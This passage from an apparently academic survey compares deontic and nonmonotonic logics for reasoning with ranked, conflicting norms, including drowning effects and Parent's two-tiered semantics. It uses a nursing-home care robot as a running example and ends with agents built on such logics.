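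Hansen's position is stronger, at least for a robot that can choose which situations to bring about. A nursing home could easily create the same pattern by accident. Its norms, from strongest to weakest, might be that a robot carrying medicine must stay out of the kitchen, that the robot must fetch the lunch trays from the kitchen at noon, and that it must pick up the medicine for the afternoon round at noon. The step-by-step procedure sends the robot into the kitchen with the medicine. Under Horty's logic, it picks up the medicine and the residents go without lunch, whereas under Hansen's it fetches lunch and leaves the medicine for later.

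The designer could also remove the puzzle by rewriting the strongest norm. Hansen suggests that your mother may have meant "don't drink and drive", an unconditional ban on a combination. All the methods then give the right answer. His test for whether the rewriting is legitimate is whether making the condition false would count as complying. Leaving the medicine outside is a good way to keep it out of the kitchen, so the home can ban the combination. It could not rewrite the norm about falls in the same way, because preventing a fall is not a way of helping someone who has fallen.

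### The care robot's norm base and its output

With the robot's ranking, strongest-first selection under out₃ goes as follows:

1. The norm about helping Ben goes in.
2. The delivery norm stays out, because help and deliver together violate the constraint.
3. The norms about locking the cabinet and telling Ada both go in, whichever of them comes first.

The output is help, lock and tell. Rejecting the delivery norm doesn't cause the weaker norms to be rejected, because the selection tests each norm separately. The other methods give the same output, since no weak norm in this norm base triggers a stronger one. The choice of output operation affects only when the duty to tell Ada arises. Under out₁ it arises once ¬deliver is a fact, and under out₃ it arises as soon as Ben falls.

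The stored norms, the selected norms and the output are distinct, and the table compares them in five cases. For the last case, the designer has narrowed the condition of the help norm to "fallen and unattended".

| Case | Norm base | Selected norms | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben has fallen | all four | help, lock, tell | help, lock, tell |
| Ben has fallen, but the robot promised nothing | all four | all four | help, lock, tell |
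| Ben has fallen, but the designer left out the delivery norm | help, lock, tell | help, lock, tell | help, lock, tell |
| Nobody has fallen, and the robot stood idle until after noon | all four | help, lock, tell | lock, tell |
| A nurse is with Ben | all four | all four | deliver, lock |

The first three cases again have the same output, but comparing the norm base with the selection shows whether the robot owed Ada a delivery. A norm whose condition is false stays in the selection because it causes no conflict. An overridden norm is in the base but not the selection. Arieli and colleagues define a minimal correction norm set as a minimal set of norms whose removal restores consistency. In the first case, the ranking picks the set that contains only the delivery norm.

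The delivery norm is also missing from the selection when the robot stood idle, because it contradicts the constraint ¬deliver. The selection therefore doesn't distinguish a broken promise from an overridden one. Someone reviewing the afternoon can fix this by removing ¬deliver from the constraints but keeping it among the facts. The idle robot's output then includes deliver, while the facts include ¬deliver, so the robot violated that duty. If Ben had fallen, the delivery norm would still be missing, because it conflicts with helping him. The constraints need to include ¬deliver when the robot is deciding what to do next, but not when someone is judging what it did.

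### Arguments in a graph

Formal argumentation represents these conflicts as a graph whose nodes are arguments, which here are chains of norms. Two arguments conflict if one leads to the opposite of a conclusion in the other, and an arrow runs from each argument to those it defeats. A stable extension is a set of arguments that do not defeat each other but together defeat every argument outside the set. Liao, Oren and colleagues (2017) build the arguments from paths in another graph, whose nodes are statements and whose edges are norms, each with a number for its priority.

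The party puzzle has three arguments:

- **Drink:** party → drink
- **Don't drive:** party → drink → ¬drive
- **Drive:** party → drive

The methods differ in how they compare "don't drive" with "drive". If a chain is only as strong as its weakest norm (weakest link), "don't drive" has the strength of your acquaintance's request and loses to your friend's. The remaining arguments support drinking and driving, as in the step-by-step procedure. If only the last norm in the chain counts (last link), "don't drive" has the strength of your mother's instruction and wins, as in Brewka and Eiter's method. Liao and colleagues show that weakest link and last link represent these two methods when no norms are tied.

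Hansen's answer is harder to represent, because it requires rejecting "drink", and no norm forbids drinking. The 2017 paper adds extra defeats, so that when "drive" defeats "don't drive", it also defeats the part of the "don't drive" chain that ends in its weakest norm, "drink". *Prioritized Norms and Defaults in Formal Argumentation* (Liao, Oren and colleagues, 2016) instead adds permissions that run in the opposite direction to the norms. Your mother's "if you drink, don't drive" produces "if you drive, you may refuse a drink". Together with your friend's request, this gives an argument against drinking that outranks your acquaintance's.

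Straßer and Pardo found counterexamples to both constructions. In the 2016 version, a permission can trigger a further norm, as if the agent did everything it is permitted to do, and this can defeat an obligation that Hansen's method preserves. The 2017 version can fail when norms are tied, which matters for the care robot because its duties to lock the cabinet and to tell Ada have the same rank. Straßer and Pardo also show that last link does not always match Brewka and Eiter's method. They translate Hansen's method and the version of Brewka and Eiter's method that solves the party puzzle, and prove that both translations work for rankings with ties.

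Their language has only simple statements and their negations, so the robot again needs a separate norm, fallen → ¬deliver, to represent the shortage of time. After Ben's fall, the graph contains an argument for delivering the tablets and a stronger argument against it, with an arrow from the stronger to the weaker. The stable extension leaves out the argument for delivery, but the graph still contains it. The graph would not contain it if the robot had promised nothing or the designer had forgotten the norm behind it. If Ada asks why her tablets did not come, a nurse can find the argument for bringing them and follow the arrow back to Ben's fall.

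## How one conflict can silence unrelated lower-ranked norms

Under Hansen's method and its rivals, the robot keeps the medicine cabinet locked while it helps Ben, because these methods all test each norm separately. Possibilistic logic and System Z, two standard systems for reasoning with ranked beliefs, instead find the level at which a contradiction arises and discard everything at or below it, including statements unrelated to the contradiction. Benferhat, Cayrol and colleagues named this the drowning effect in *Inconsistency management and prioritized syntax-based entailment* (1993). *Defeasible Conditional Obligation in a Two-tiered Preference-based Semantics (Extended Version)* (2026) discusses a different effect under the same name, in which a general obligation disappears because it has an exception. The fuller name "belief-base drowning" distinguishes the first effect from the second.

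### The inconsistency level

A possibilistic knowledge base K is a set of pairs (φ, a), where φ is a statement and the weight a is a minimum for how certain it is. The weights normally lie between 0 and 1, but only their order matters, so whole numbers will do. A conclusion is as certain as the weakest statement in its proof. Dubois and Prade (2015), in *Inconsistency Management from the Standpoint of Possibilistic Logic*, define the inconsistency level of K as

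inc(K) = max{a : K ⊢ (⊥, a)}

Here ⊥ stands for a contradiction. The level inc(K) is the highest weight *a* such that the statements with weight *a* or more contradict each other, or 0 if K is consistent. Possibilistic inference uses only the statements with weights above inc(K).

The rest is discarded because a contradiction entails everything. If K yields a contradiction at level 2, it also yields, at level 2, the negation of every statement, so there is a stronger proof against any statement with weight 1. Benferhat and colleagues describe drowning as a weakened form of this explosion. The ranking confines the damage to the lower levels.

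### The care robot's lost duties

Stronger statements get higher weights, so a norm with a lower level number in the robot's norm table gets a higher weight. The designer also has to read each norm as a statement about what a fully obedient robot does, such as "if someone has fallen, the robot helps".

| Weight | Statements | Consistent with everything above? | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | promised, fallen, ¬(help ∧ deliver) | yes | yes |
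| 3 | fallen → help | yes | yes |
| 2 | promised → deliver | no | no |
| 1 | lock, ¬deliver → tell | yes | no |

The inconsistency level is 2. The remaining statements entail help and ¬deliver, but neither lock nor tell. The robot goes to Ben and may leave the cabinet open. It has no duty to tell Ada, even though it has concluded that it will not deliver her tablets, because the norm that requires telling her in that case has been dropped.

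Duties to inform or apologise are especially likely to drown. They matter mainly when a more important duty goes unfulfilled, and they usually rank below that duty, so they are removed by the same conflict that makes them relevant. The designer could rank telling Ada above delivering her tablets, but then the ranking would no longer reflect how much each duty matters.

A conflict between equally ranked norms at the top of the ranking is worse. If Ben and Cal fall at the same moment and the robot can reach only one of them, the inconsistency level is 3. The logic then drops both norms about helping, so the robot has no duty to help either man.

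### Penguins without wings

System Z, which Judea Pearl introduced in 1990, calculates the ranking from the rules. For example, the rules might be that birds fly, birds have wings, penguins are birds, and penguins do not fly. A rule belongs to the lowest level if it can apply and hold in some situation that breaks no other rule. The two rules about birds meet this test because a flying, winged bird that is not a penguin breaks no rule. The two rules about penguins fail it because every penguin breaks at least one of the four rules. Removing the lowest level and repeating the test on the remaining rules puts the penguin rules on the next level up.

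System Z ranks how abnormal a situation is by the highest-level rule it breaks. A flightless penguin already breaks the rule that birds fly. If it also lacks wings, it breaks the rule that birds have wings, but that rule is on the same level, so the penguin is no more abnormal. It therefore does not follow in System Z that penguins have wings, as *Nonmonotonic Inferences with Qualitative Conditionals based on Preferred Structures on Worlds* (2020) illustrates. Similarly, once the robot has failed to deliver the tablets, leaving the cabinet open makes its conduct no worse by this measure.

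### Counting norms or comparing sets

Lexicographic inference, which Benferhat and colleagues proposed as a remedy, counts statements at each level. Yahi, Benferhat and colleagues (2008), in *A Lexicographic Inference for Partially Preordered Belief Bases*, give the definition. To compare two consistent subsets, find the highest level at which they contain different numbers of statements, and prefer the one with more. A conclusion follows if every most preferred subset entails it. For the robot there are two candidates that keep all the facts:

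| Norms kept | At weight 3 | At weight 2 | At weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| help, lock, tell | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| deliver, lock, tell | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The first is preferred at weight 3, so the robot ought to help Ben, lock the cabinet and tell Ada. Counting broken rules also leads to the conclusion that penguins have wings, because a penguin with wings breaks one rule about birds and a penguin without them breaks two.

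Inclusion-based selection compares two subsets at the highest level where they differ, and prefers one only if its statements at that level include all of the other's and at least one more. This gives the same answer for Ben and Ada. But suppose Ben and Cal have fallen in one room and Dee in another, the three norms are equally strong, and the robot can reach only one room. Counting sends the robot to Ben and Cal, while inclusion-based selection leaves the choice open because neither set includes the other.

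Counting seems right in that case, but the result depends on how the designer divides the norms. If the home has one norm to go to Dee and another to stay with her until a nurse comes, going to Dee's room also satisfies two norms. Benferhat and colleagues note that methods of this kind can treat logically equivalent sets of statements differently.

Another drawback of inclusion is that it violates rational monotony, the principle that new information should not remove a conclusion unless one had already concluded that the information was false. Suppose Ben and Cal fall in different rooms and the robot can help only one of them. It has three equally strong norms, which are to help Ben, to help Cal, and to phone a nurse if it helps Cal. Helping Ben also involves phoning a nurse, so the robot ought to phone either way. It then learns that there is no signal in Cal's room, which it had no reason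 to rule out. Under inclusion, it may still go to Cal, so it no longer has a duty to phone. Under counting, going to Ben satisfies one more norm than going to Cal, so the robot ought to help Ben and phone.

Benferhat and colleagues report that inclusion fails even a weakened version of rational monotony, while lexicographic inference satisfies the full principle. This supports counting when reasoning about beliefs, but less clearly when reasoning about duties, since a phone signal seems a poor reason to prefer Ben to Cal if their claims are equal.

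Every possibilistic conclusion is also a conclusion of the other two methods, so both remedies only add to what the robot can derive. According to Yahi and colleagues, lexicographic inference came out best in a 2004 psychological study by Benferhat, Bonnefon and Da Silva Neves that compared several inference relations. The study concerned default reasoning, so it is evidence about how people draw conclusions from rules like the one about birds, not about what they think a robot owes to Ada.

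### What counting costs to compute

Finding the inconsistency level is comparatively easy. A program can test whether the top half of the levels is consistent and keep halving the range that remains, so 100 levels need at most seven checks.

Lexicographic inference has to search among subsets. *Lexicographic Entailment, Syntax Splitting and the Drowning Problem*, by Heyninck, Kern-Isberner and Meyer, cites a proof that this inference is complete for the class Pᴺᴾ. Problems in this class can require many calls to a procedure that decides questions such as whether a set of statements is consistent, and each question can itself be hard. The result holds even if every rule's condition is a conjunction of simple statements and its conclusion is a simple statement or the negation of one. Defeasible deontic logic also protects the cabinet norm and is much faster, but its language is simpler.

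### Safely supported conclusions

Another remedy keeps the weights and compares the reasons for and against each stored statement. A reason for a conclusion is a minimal consistent set of stored statements that entails it. A reason is as strong as its weakest member.

| Norm | Strongest reason for it | Strongest reason against it |
|---|---|---|
| fallen → help | 3 | 2 |
| promised → deliver | 2 | 3 |
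| ⊤ → lock | 1 | 0 |
| ¬deliver → tell | 2 | 0 |

The last norm scores 2 because the delivery norm supports "deliver", and delivering would automatically make the statement "if the robot does not deliver, it tells Ada" true. A conclusion is safely supported if it has a reason whose lowest score "for" is higher than its highest score "against". Locking the cabinet passes because 1 is greater than 0, and helping Ben passes because 3 is greater than 2.

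The obligation to tell Ada fails. The robot can derive it only through the norm about helping Ben, which is how it knows that it will not deliver. The norm about helping Ben has a score of 2 against it, and the lowest score for any part of the reason is also 2. The cabinet norm is therefore safe, but Ada still gets no message.

Dubois and Prade state in *A possibilistic analysis of inconsistency* that this method is equivalent to a simpler one, which finds every minimal inconsistent set and deletes only its weakest statements. The care robot case is a counterexample, because the simpler method deletes only the delivery norm, and the remaining statements entail that the robot tells Ada.

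Deletion suits the robot better in this case, and it removes only norms that are involved in a conflict. But it considers each conflict in isolation. If Ben and Cal fall together, both norms are the weakest in their conflict, so it deletes both and the robot again has no duty to help either. In the fire near Ada's room, it deletes the norm about Ben and also deletes the delivery norm unnecessarily. Lexicographic and inclusion-based selection handle both cases correctly.

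### Independence between norms

Drowning can also be seen as a failure of independence. A method satisfies syntax splitting if, whenever a set of rules divides into two parts that share no vocabulary, its conclusions about one part do not depend on the other. The cabinet norm shares no vocabulary with the robot's other norms, so any method with this property still concludes that the robot should keep the cabinet locked, whatever happens to Ben.

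Syntax splitting does not protect the message to Ada, because the norms about delivering and telling both mention delivery. The penguin example has the same problem, since the rules about wings and flight both mention birds. Heyninck and colleagues construct a variant of System Z that satisfies syntax splitting and still suffers from drowning. They also note that syntax splitting does not make lexicographic inference faster in the worst case, though it often lets a program ignore rules irrelevant to a question.

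Heyninck, Kern-Isberner and colleagues, in *Conditional Syntax Splitting for Non-monotonic Inference Operators*, therefore allow the parts to share vocabulary. Once the shared facts are settled, nothing else about one part may affect conclusions about the other. This requirement applies only if the division is safe, meaning no situation described in one part's vocabulary forces a breach of a rule in the other.

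The robot's norms divide safely into two groups that share only the term "deliver". Whatever has happened to Ben, the robot can comply with the norm about telling Ada by telling her. Whether or not it delivers or tells her, nobody may have fallen and it may have promised nothing, in which case it breaks neither of the other two norms. A method that satisfies conditional syntax splitting must therefore treat Ben's fall as irrelevant to telling Ada. If the robot ought to tell her when it does not deliver, it still ought to when Ben has also fallen. Lexicographic inference and System W both satisfy conditional syntax splitting. System W ranks rules as System Z does but compares broken rules by inclusion. These results assume that the method calculates its own ranking, so they would need checking for a ranking that the home supplies.

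### Strength in prioritised argumentation

*Simple Contrapositive Assumption-Based Argumentation Part II* (Arieli and Heyninck, 2021) studies graphs in which a set of assumptions attacks another assumption by implying its negation. An attack succeeds only if the attacking set is at least as strong as its target, so the results depend on how one measures a set's strength.

If a set's strength is measured by its weakest member, the stable extensions are exactly the sets that inclusion-based selection prefers. The robot's cabinet norm then survives. Arieli and Heyninck also prove that, with this measure, joining two frameworks that share no vocabulary does not change any conclusion about either.

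The problem comes from ranking a set of norms by its strongest member. Suppose the robot has equally strong duties to deliver to Ada and to Cal, and the home adds a very weak norm against making two deliveries before lunch. The weak norm and the duty to Cal together rule out delivering to Ada, and because the set includes the duty to Cal, it counts as equal in strength to the duty to Ada. The duty to Ada therefore no longer follows from every stable extension, even though no norm of its own rank conflicts with it.

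Under Arieli and Heyninck's definition, a system avoids drowning if adding assumptions weaker than all the existing ones never removes a conclusion. They prove that a system meets this requirement if adding members to a set never makes the set stronger. The requirement protects strong norms from weak ones, so it differs from the one Benferhat and colleagues had in mind. Possibilistic inference meets Arieli and Heyninck's requirement because new statements at the bottom cannot affect what lies above the inconsistency level, but it still discards the duty to lock the cabinet.

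### When discarding the lower levels makes sense

Weights in possibilistic logic measure certainty. Benferhat, Dubois and Prade, in *An overview of inconsistency-tolerant inferences in prioritized knowledge bases*, mention an expert who ranks pieces of information by how certain or strong they are. A contradiction can then be a good reason to doubt more than the statements involved. Suppose the robot trusts its camera more than the night nurse's notes, and the notes more than residents' gossip. If the camera shows that the notes are wrong about which room Ben is in, the robot has some reason to doubt the other notes. If it stops relying on the notes, it would be odd to keep relying on gossip. It can also check the facts before it acts.

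A ranking of duties measures importance, and a less important duty can be just as certain as a more important one. The duties to Ben and Ada conflict because time is short, which is no evidence that it is permissible to leave the cabinet unlocked. Suspending a duty is also not cautious in the way that suspending a belief often is. A robot with no view about whether the cabinet is locked can go and check, but a robot with no duty to lock it may leave the medicines where a confused resident can take them.

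A conflict between norms sometimes exposes an unreliable source. For example, a temporary manager might misread the home's rules and enter a batch of new norms, one of which requires the robot to leave fallen residents where they are. When this contradicts the norm about helping, the home should suspend the whole batch until somebody has checked it. But the reason for doubt is who wrote the norms, not their rank. Possibilistic inference goes by rank, so it would keep any of the manager's norms that ranked above the conflict and discard the pharmacist's sound instruction to lock the cabinet.

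## How a general obligation can vanish because it has an exception

Belief-base drowning removes norms that have nothing to do with a conflict. In deontic drowning, a system loses a general obligation because its norm base also contains an exception to it, even if nobody has said that the exception applies. (Some systems also lose an obligation when someone violates it, as with the ban on killing in Forrester's example.) The rules about asparagus can illustrate both effects. In full, there are three:

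1. Do not eat with your fingers: O(¬fingers).
2. Put your napkin on your lap: O(napkin).
3. If the dish is asparagus, eat with your fingers: O(fingers | asparagus).

A logic has belief-base drowning if it implies that a guest with asparagus no longer needs a napkin, and deontic drowning if it no longer implies O(¬fingers) at all, simply because rule 3 exists.

The example comes from *Deontic logic as founded on nonmonotonic logic* (Horty 1993), which argues that nonmonotonic logic may suit everyday reasoning about norms better than the usual modal logics. If rule 1 is the only rule, it should cover asparagus, since a child told not to eat with her fingers would assume it did. Once rule 3 is added, rule 1 should no longer cover asparagus, but the napkin rule still should. Horty's default logic gives these results easily, but they are harder to get from logics that rank worlds.

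### The dilemma for rankings of worlds

If O(B | A) again means that B holds in all the best A-worlds, rules 1 and 3 have an unwelcome consequence:

1. By rule 1, nobody eats with their fingers in the best worlds overall.
2. Suppose the dish is asparagus in one of those worlds. No world is better, so it is also one of the best asparagus worlds.
3. By rule 3, the guest eats with her fingers there, which contradicts step 1.
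4. So none of the best worlds contains asparagus, which means O(¬asparagus).

The exception is now forbidden only because it is an exception. In *Defeasible Conditional Obligation in a Two-tiered Preference-based Semantics* (2026), Parent calls this the fallacy of the prohibited exception. It is an instance of the "forbidden conflict" pattern, which suits promises but not exceptions.

Changing the ranking of worlds can avoid the fallacy. In a method that Parent takes from Delgrande, a world does not violate a general obligation if a more specific one overrides it there. Eating asparagus with one's fingers is then as good as eating soup with a spoon, and asparagus is no longer forbidden. But the best worlds now include some where guests eat with their fingers, so the general obligation O(¬fingers) is false.

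Parent points out that this is a problem for checking compliance, because one can only check whether someone has violated an obligation if the obligation holds. Suppose the only recorded facts are that a guest had soup and ate with her fingers. To report a violation, a program needs O(¬fingers | soup), which fails because the guest also has asparagus in some of the best soup worlds. The program can report her only if the record also rules out asparagus and every other exception in the norm base. In the nursing home, the program could not report a robot for standing idle until noon unless someone had recorded that Ada was not fasting.

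### Parent's two orderings

Van der Torre had already ranked worlds both by how normal and by how ideal they are. Parent gives each ranking its own set of rules and method. A theory consists of a set Γ of facts and statements about what is possible or necessary, a set of obligations, and a set of normality rules. A normality rule A ⇒ B means "if A, then normally B".

**Normality.** A world is more normal if it breaks fewer normality rules, and the most specific rules are compared first. Under the two rules in Parent's example, one does not normally eat asparagus, but at the restaurant one normally does. If both rules counted equally, a restaurant meal would be equally abnormal with or without asparagus, so the second rule would be false. Comparing the restaurant rule first, because it is more specific, makes a restaurant meal more normal with asparagus than without.

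This is the lexicographic method, and it would be wrong for obligations. Someone eating asparagus with her fingers breaks rule 1, so her world would rank below one without asparagus, and asparagus would again be forbidden.

**Override.** One obligation overrides another if it meets three conditions:

- Given Γ, nobody can fulfil both.
- Its condition entails the other's condition, but not the reverse.
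- Its condition is logically consistent with what the other obligation requires.

The asparagus rule meets all three conditions for rule 1. The last condition is the repair that van der Torre called ad hoc. It stops contrary-to-duty obligations, such as "if you kill, kill gently", from counting as overrides. Parent and van der Torre use similar tests to restrict an inference rule. The restricted rule allows circumstances to be added to an obligation's condition unless they trigger an overriding norm.

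The violation set V(w) contains every obligation whose condition holds in world w but whose demand does not, unless the condition of an obligation that overrides it also holds in w.

Parent's informal explanation differs slightly because it requires the overriding obligation to be obeyed as well as triggered. Suppose the robot must spend noon in the dining room, but must go to the front door if the fire bell rings at noon. The bell rings and the robot idles in a corridor. The robot violates only the duty to go to the door under the formal definition, but both duties under the informal one. The formal definition is better for exceptions, because nobody needs the robot in the dining room once the bell rings.

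**Ideality.** World w is at least as good as world u if u violates every obligation that w violates, that is, if V(w) ⊆ V(u). Two worlds that violate different obligations may be incomparable.

**Truth condition.** The two rankings come together in the definition of obligation:

O(B | A) is true if and only if there is a v ∈ max_N(A ∧ B) such that no u ∈ max_N(A ∧ ¬B) is at least as good as v.

Here max_N(A ∧ B) is the set of the most normal worlds where A and B hold. The condition uses these worlds because someone who states an obligation usually assumes that circumstances are as normal as A allows. If there are no normality rules, the condition is the same as in Goble's logic DP.

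A theory entails O(B | A) if O(B | A) is true in every model that satisfies Γ and whose two rankings come from the stored rules. The logic is nonmonotonic because adding a rule can change these rankings.

### Working through the asparagus case

Take the three rules of etiquette and the normality rule ⊤ ⇒ ¬asparagus, and assume that every consistent combination of circumstances occurs in some world. There are four kinds of world in which the guest uses her napkin:

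| Dish | Eats with fingers? | Normality | Violates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not asparagus | no | most normal | nothing |
| Not asparagus | yes | most normal | rule 1 |
| Asparagus | yes | less normal | nothing |
| Asparagus | no | less normal | rule 3 |

Each has a counterpart without the napkin, which also violates rule 2. The results are as follows:

- **O(¬fingers) is true.** The most normal worlds where the guest eats with her fingers are in the second row. They all violate rule 1, so none is as good as the world in the first row. Without the normality ranking, the third row would count too, and the obligation would drown.
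- **O(¬asparagus) is false.** The most normal worlds with asparagus include the third row, which violates nothing and is therefore at least as good as any world without asparagus. It does not matter that asparagus is less normal, because normality and ideality are separate.
- **O(fingers | asparagus) is true, and O(¬fingers | asparagus) is false.** Among the asparagus worlds, only those where the guest uses her fingers can be free of violations.
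- **O(napkin | asparagus) is true.** The clash over fingers does not affect the napkin.

The program can now report the guest who ate soup with her fingers. O(¬fingers | soup) is true because the most normal soup worlds contain no asparagus. If the record mentions asparagus, the program has to test O(¬fingers | asparagus) instead, which is false. It cannot check only the general rule, O(¬fingers), because that rule remains true and the program would also report guests who ate asparagus with their fingers.

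### When the general rule is safe

Parent's no-drowning proposition gives conditions under which the theory entails an overridden obligation O(B | A):

1. O(B | A) is among the stored obligations.
2. At least one stored obligation overrides it.
3. For every obligation that overrides it, the theory contains a normality rule saying that its condition does not normally hold.
4. Γ contains the statement that A and B can hold together.
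5. The theory entails that the most normal worlds do not all comply with the obligation.

By condition 5, some of the most normal worlds overall break the obligation, so the most normal worlds that break it are among the most normal overall. By condition 3, no exception holds in those worlds, so they all count as violations. By condition 4, there is a world where A and B hold, and it does not violate the obligation. No violating world can be as good as that one, so O(B | A) is true.

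Condition 3 requires the designer to add a normality rule for each exception. It also assumes that exceptions are unusual, so table manners at an event where asparagus is usually served would need a different treatment.

The situation that condition 5 excludes can cause the drowning again, though Parent regards it as arguably a separate issue. Suppose guests have excellent manners, and someone adds the rule fingers ⇒ asparagus, meaning that anyone who eats with their fingers is normally eating asparagus. This rule is more specific than ⊤ ⇒ ¬asparagus, so the most normal worlds where a guest uses her fingers now contain asparagus. Some of these worlds violate nothing, and O(¬fingers) becomes false.

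The same can happen in a well-run nursing home. Suppose the resident is nearly always fasting when a robot fails to deliver promised tablets, and the designer records this as a normality rule. The general duty to deliver promised tablets then disappears because robots so rarely neglect it. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so an obligation can survive when condition 5 fails, though the designer would have to check whether it does.

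### The link to constrained output

Parent also translates the obligations into input/output logic. Each becomes a pair whose condition excludes everything that overrides it:

(¬asparagus, ¬fingers), (asparagus, fingers), (⊤, napkin)

Writing exceptions into a rule is an old idea, but here a program can do it from the stored norms. Parent proves, for the operation out₄ with throughput, that B holds in all the best A-worlds exactly when B follows from every maximal set of translated norms whose output is consistent with the input A. The extended version of the paper contains the full proof.

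The result applies only to the part of the system without normality rules, where the general rule still drowns. If nobody has mentioned the dish, the output is that one ought to use one's fingers if and only if the dish is asparagus. It does not include an obligation not to use one's fingers.

For Parent's own operator, the proof goes in only one direction. Whatever the input/output system yields is an obligation in his logic, provided the input is possible. But if two duties conflict and neither overrides the other, his logic can yield both, while the input/output system yields only a duty to fulfil one or the other.

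The translation also inherits the problem that Hansen illustrated with the driving licence, and so does the ranking of worlds that it matches.

### Norms and expectations in description logic

Parent's operator mixes what people should do with what they can expect. Suppose patients on a surgical ward are normally fasting, and fasting patients must not have the tablets they were promised. The logic then implies that if a patient on that ward was promised tablets, the robot ought not to deliver them. This conclusion is only as reliable as the expectation that the patient is fasting, but it looks like any other obligation. A careful designer would want the robot to check the patient's chart before acting on it.

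Casini, Meyer and colleagues, in *Deontic Defeasible Description Logic* (2026), keep the two kinds of conclusion apart. Description logics are languages for stating how classes of things are related, such as "every penguin is a bird". Their system ranks individuals instead of worlds, once by how well they fit expectations and once by how well they comply with norms. It distinguishes an ordinary obligation from a presumptive one:

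- **Obligation:** members of class C ought to be D if all the Cs that comply best with the norms are D.
- **Presumptive obligation:** members of class C presumably ought to be D if, among the most typical Cs, all those that comply best are D.

In one example, adults usually work, while PhD students are usually adults who do not work. Workers ought to pay tax and non-workers ought not to. So PhD students presumably ought not to pay tax, although no norm is specifically about them. PhD students who do work presumably ought to pay.

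The system is also practical, because programs can answer queries by repeatedly calling existing description logic software. The problem stays in the same complexity class as ordinary reasoning in the underlying language, although that class, EXPTIME, is still computationally demanding.

However, the exception again seems to be prohibited in another example, where PhD students ought not to pay tax but those who work ought to. Casini and colleagues classify working PhD students as exceptional, which by their definition means that anyone who violates no norm is not a working PhD student. So nobody ought to be a working PhD student. They do not draw this conclusion, but it follows in the same way as the ban on asparagus. The earlier tax example avoids it because "works" and "does not work" exclude each other, so neither norm is an exception to the other.

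Belief-base drowning also affects the system. If all PhD students had to attend a seminar, this duty would not extend to those who work, because they are an exceptional class and the method sets aside the general norms for such a class. Casini and colleagues acknowledge that the method is known to be limited in what it can infer, and suggest using stronger versions of it.

### Exceptions and outweighed duties

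Parent's logic ranks eating asparagus with one's fingers as equal to a meal where the question of using fingers never arises. This ranking is right for table manners. It is also right when Ada is fasting, provided that the designer writes the exception as "promised ∧ fasting → ¬deliver". The simpler "fasting → ¬deliver" would override nothing, because its condition does not entail "promised".

For the same reason, neither of the two main duties overrides the other when Ben falls. A fall does not entail a promise, nor a promise a fall. Parent's Proposition 6 covers obligations that nothing overrides. It states that one may add any circumstance C to the condition of such an obligation, as long as Γ says that the agent can still fulfil it in that circumstance. The robot can help Ben after making a promise, and it can deliver the tablets after a fall, though it cannot do both. If Γ contains these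 possibilities, two obligations follow:

O(help | promised ∧ fallen)

O(deliver | promised ∧ fallen)

The conflict does not cause explosion in this logic, and the duty to lock the cabinet still holds. But the logic does not determine whether the robot should help Ben or go to Ada. Helping Ben violates the duty to deliver, and going to Ada violates the duty to help. Neither violation set includes the other, so the two outcomes are incomparable. Adding a normality rule that residents do not usually fall does not change this, because the fall is already part of the condition.

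The designer could obtain a verdict by writing the norm about falls as "promised ∧ fallen → help". This is more specific than "promised → deliver" and overrides it, so the robot ought to go to Ben. But the duty to Ada is then suspended, as it would be if she were fasting. An afternoon on which Ben falls and Ada waits for her tablets ranks as high as one on which nobody falls and she gets them at noon. The norm "¬deliver → tell" would still require the robot to message her, but a norm that applied only to unfulfilled duties would not require it, because the violation set is empty.

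The nurse's arrival should end the robot's duty to help without creating a duty not to help. The logic also cannot represent this, because it lets only an opposing obligation override an obligation. Parent leaves for future research the treatment of permissions that work as exceptions.

He also leaves open how to rank obligations by strength, which he calls the most important extension. The key problem, he notes, is how this ranking should relate to the ordering of worlds by how ideal they are. Simply placing the worlds where the robot helps Ben above those where it delivers Ada's tablets would make her claim disappear, as it does in Goble's logic.

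## Artificial agents built on these logics

An agent has to choose an action at every step, even though logicians disagree about how a norm's strength relates to ideality. Researchers have designed agents that use Horty's default logic or defeasible deontic logic, both of which take a ranking of norms as input. They tested these agents in small simulated worlds with a handful of norms. Another study uses a task planner instead of a deontic logic, but it is the most direct test of what happens to a commitment when an agent leaves it to help someone else.

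### A delivery agent on a bridge

Baum, Dargasz and colleagues (2024), in *Acting for the Right Reasons*, propose adding Horty's logic to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Their agent must carry a package across a river in a grid world as fast as possible, and the only way across is a narrow bridge. People move at random and sometimes fall into the water, where they eventually drown unless the agent pulls them out. If the agent steps onto an occupied part of the bridge, it pushes the person there into the water.

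The example uses two defaults:

- bridge → wait (if someone is on the bridge, wait)
- drowning → rescue (if someone is drowning, rescue them)

Rescuing ranks above waiting. The two conflict when a person on the bridge blocks the way to a person in the water. A module called a shield generator then works out which moves to allow:

1. It reads the morally relevant facts from labels attached to the current state.
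2. It checks whether any single next move could begin to fulfil all the triggered duties. If none could, it adds to the facts that the agent cannot fulfil them together.
3. It tests every subset of the defaults to find the proper scenarios.
4. It blocks all moves that do not conform to the obligations in the proper scenario.

The agent then chooses among the remaining moves. Step 2 automatically produces the fact ¬(help ∧ deliver), which the care robot's designer had to write by hand. But this step checks only the next move. If Ben and Ada were both down the same corridor, the first move towards either would be the same, and the robot would not detect the conflict until the routes parted, so any early warning it owed Ada would be late. The designer must also supply, for every state, the list of moves that could begin each kind of act. Baum and colleagues leave it to future work for the agent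 to learn these lists.

If several proper scenarios remain, the agent picks one at random. If Ben and Cal were both on the floor and the agent had time for only one of them, it would go to one, as it should. But the module builds a shield for each state separately, so the agent would have to remember its choice. A robot that picked again at every step could turn back and forth between the two men.

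When rescuing defeats waiting, the waiting default stays in the theory and its premise stays among the facts, so the duty to wait returns once the rescue is over. The agent has no norm about people it has pushed off the bridge, but it will still try to rescue them because anyone in the water triggers the rescue default. This is the right behaviour, but the theory doesn't represent the agent as owing these people more than it owes someone who slipped.

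The defaults and their ranking come from a "moral judge", who may be a person or a program. When the agent violates an obligation, the judge tells it what it should have done and for what reason, and the agent revises its theory. Baum and colleagues distinguish actions supported by the reasons the agent has from actions supported by the reasons there really are. A judge with bad views could therefore train an agent whose actions were all wrong even though its own theory justified them.

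### Moral tasks and moral constraints

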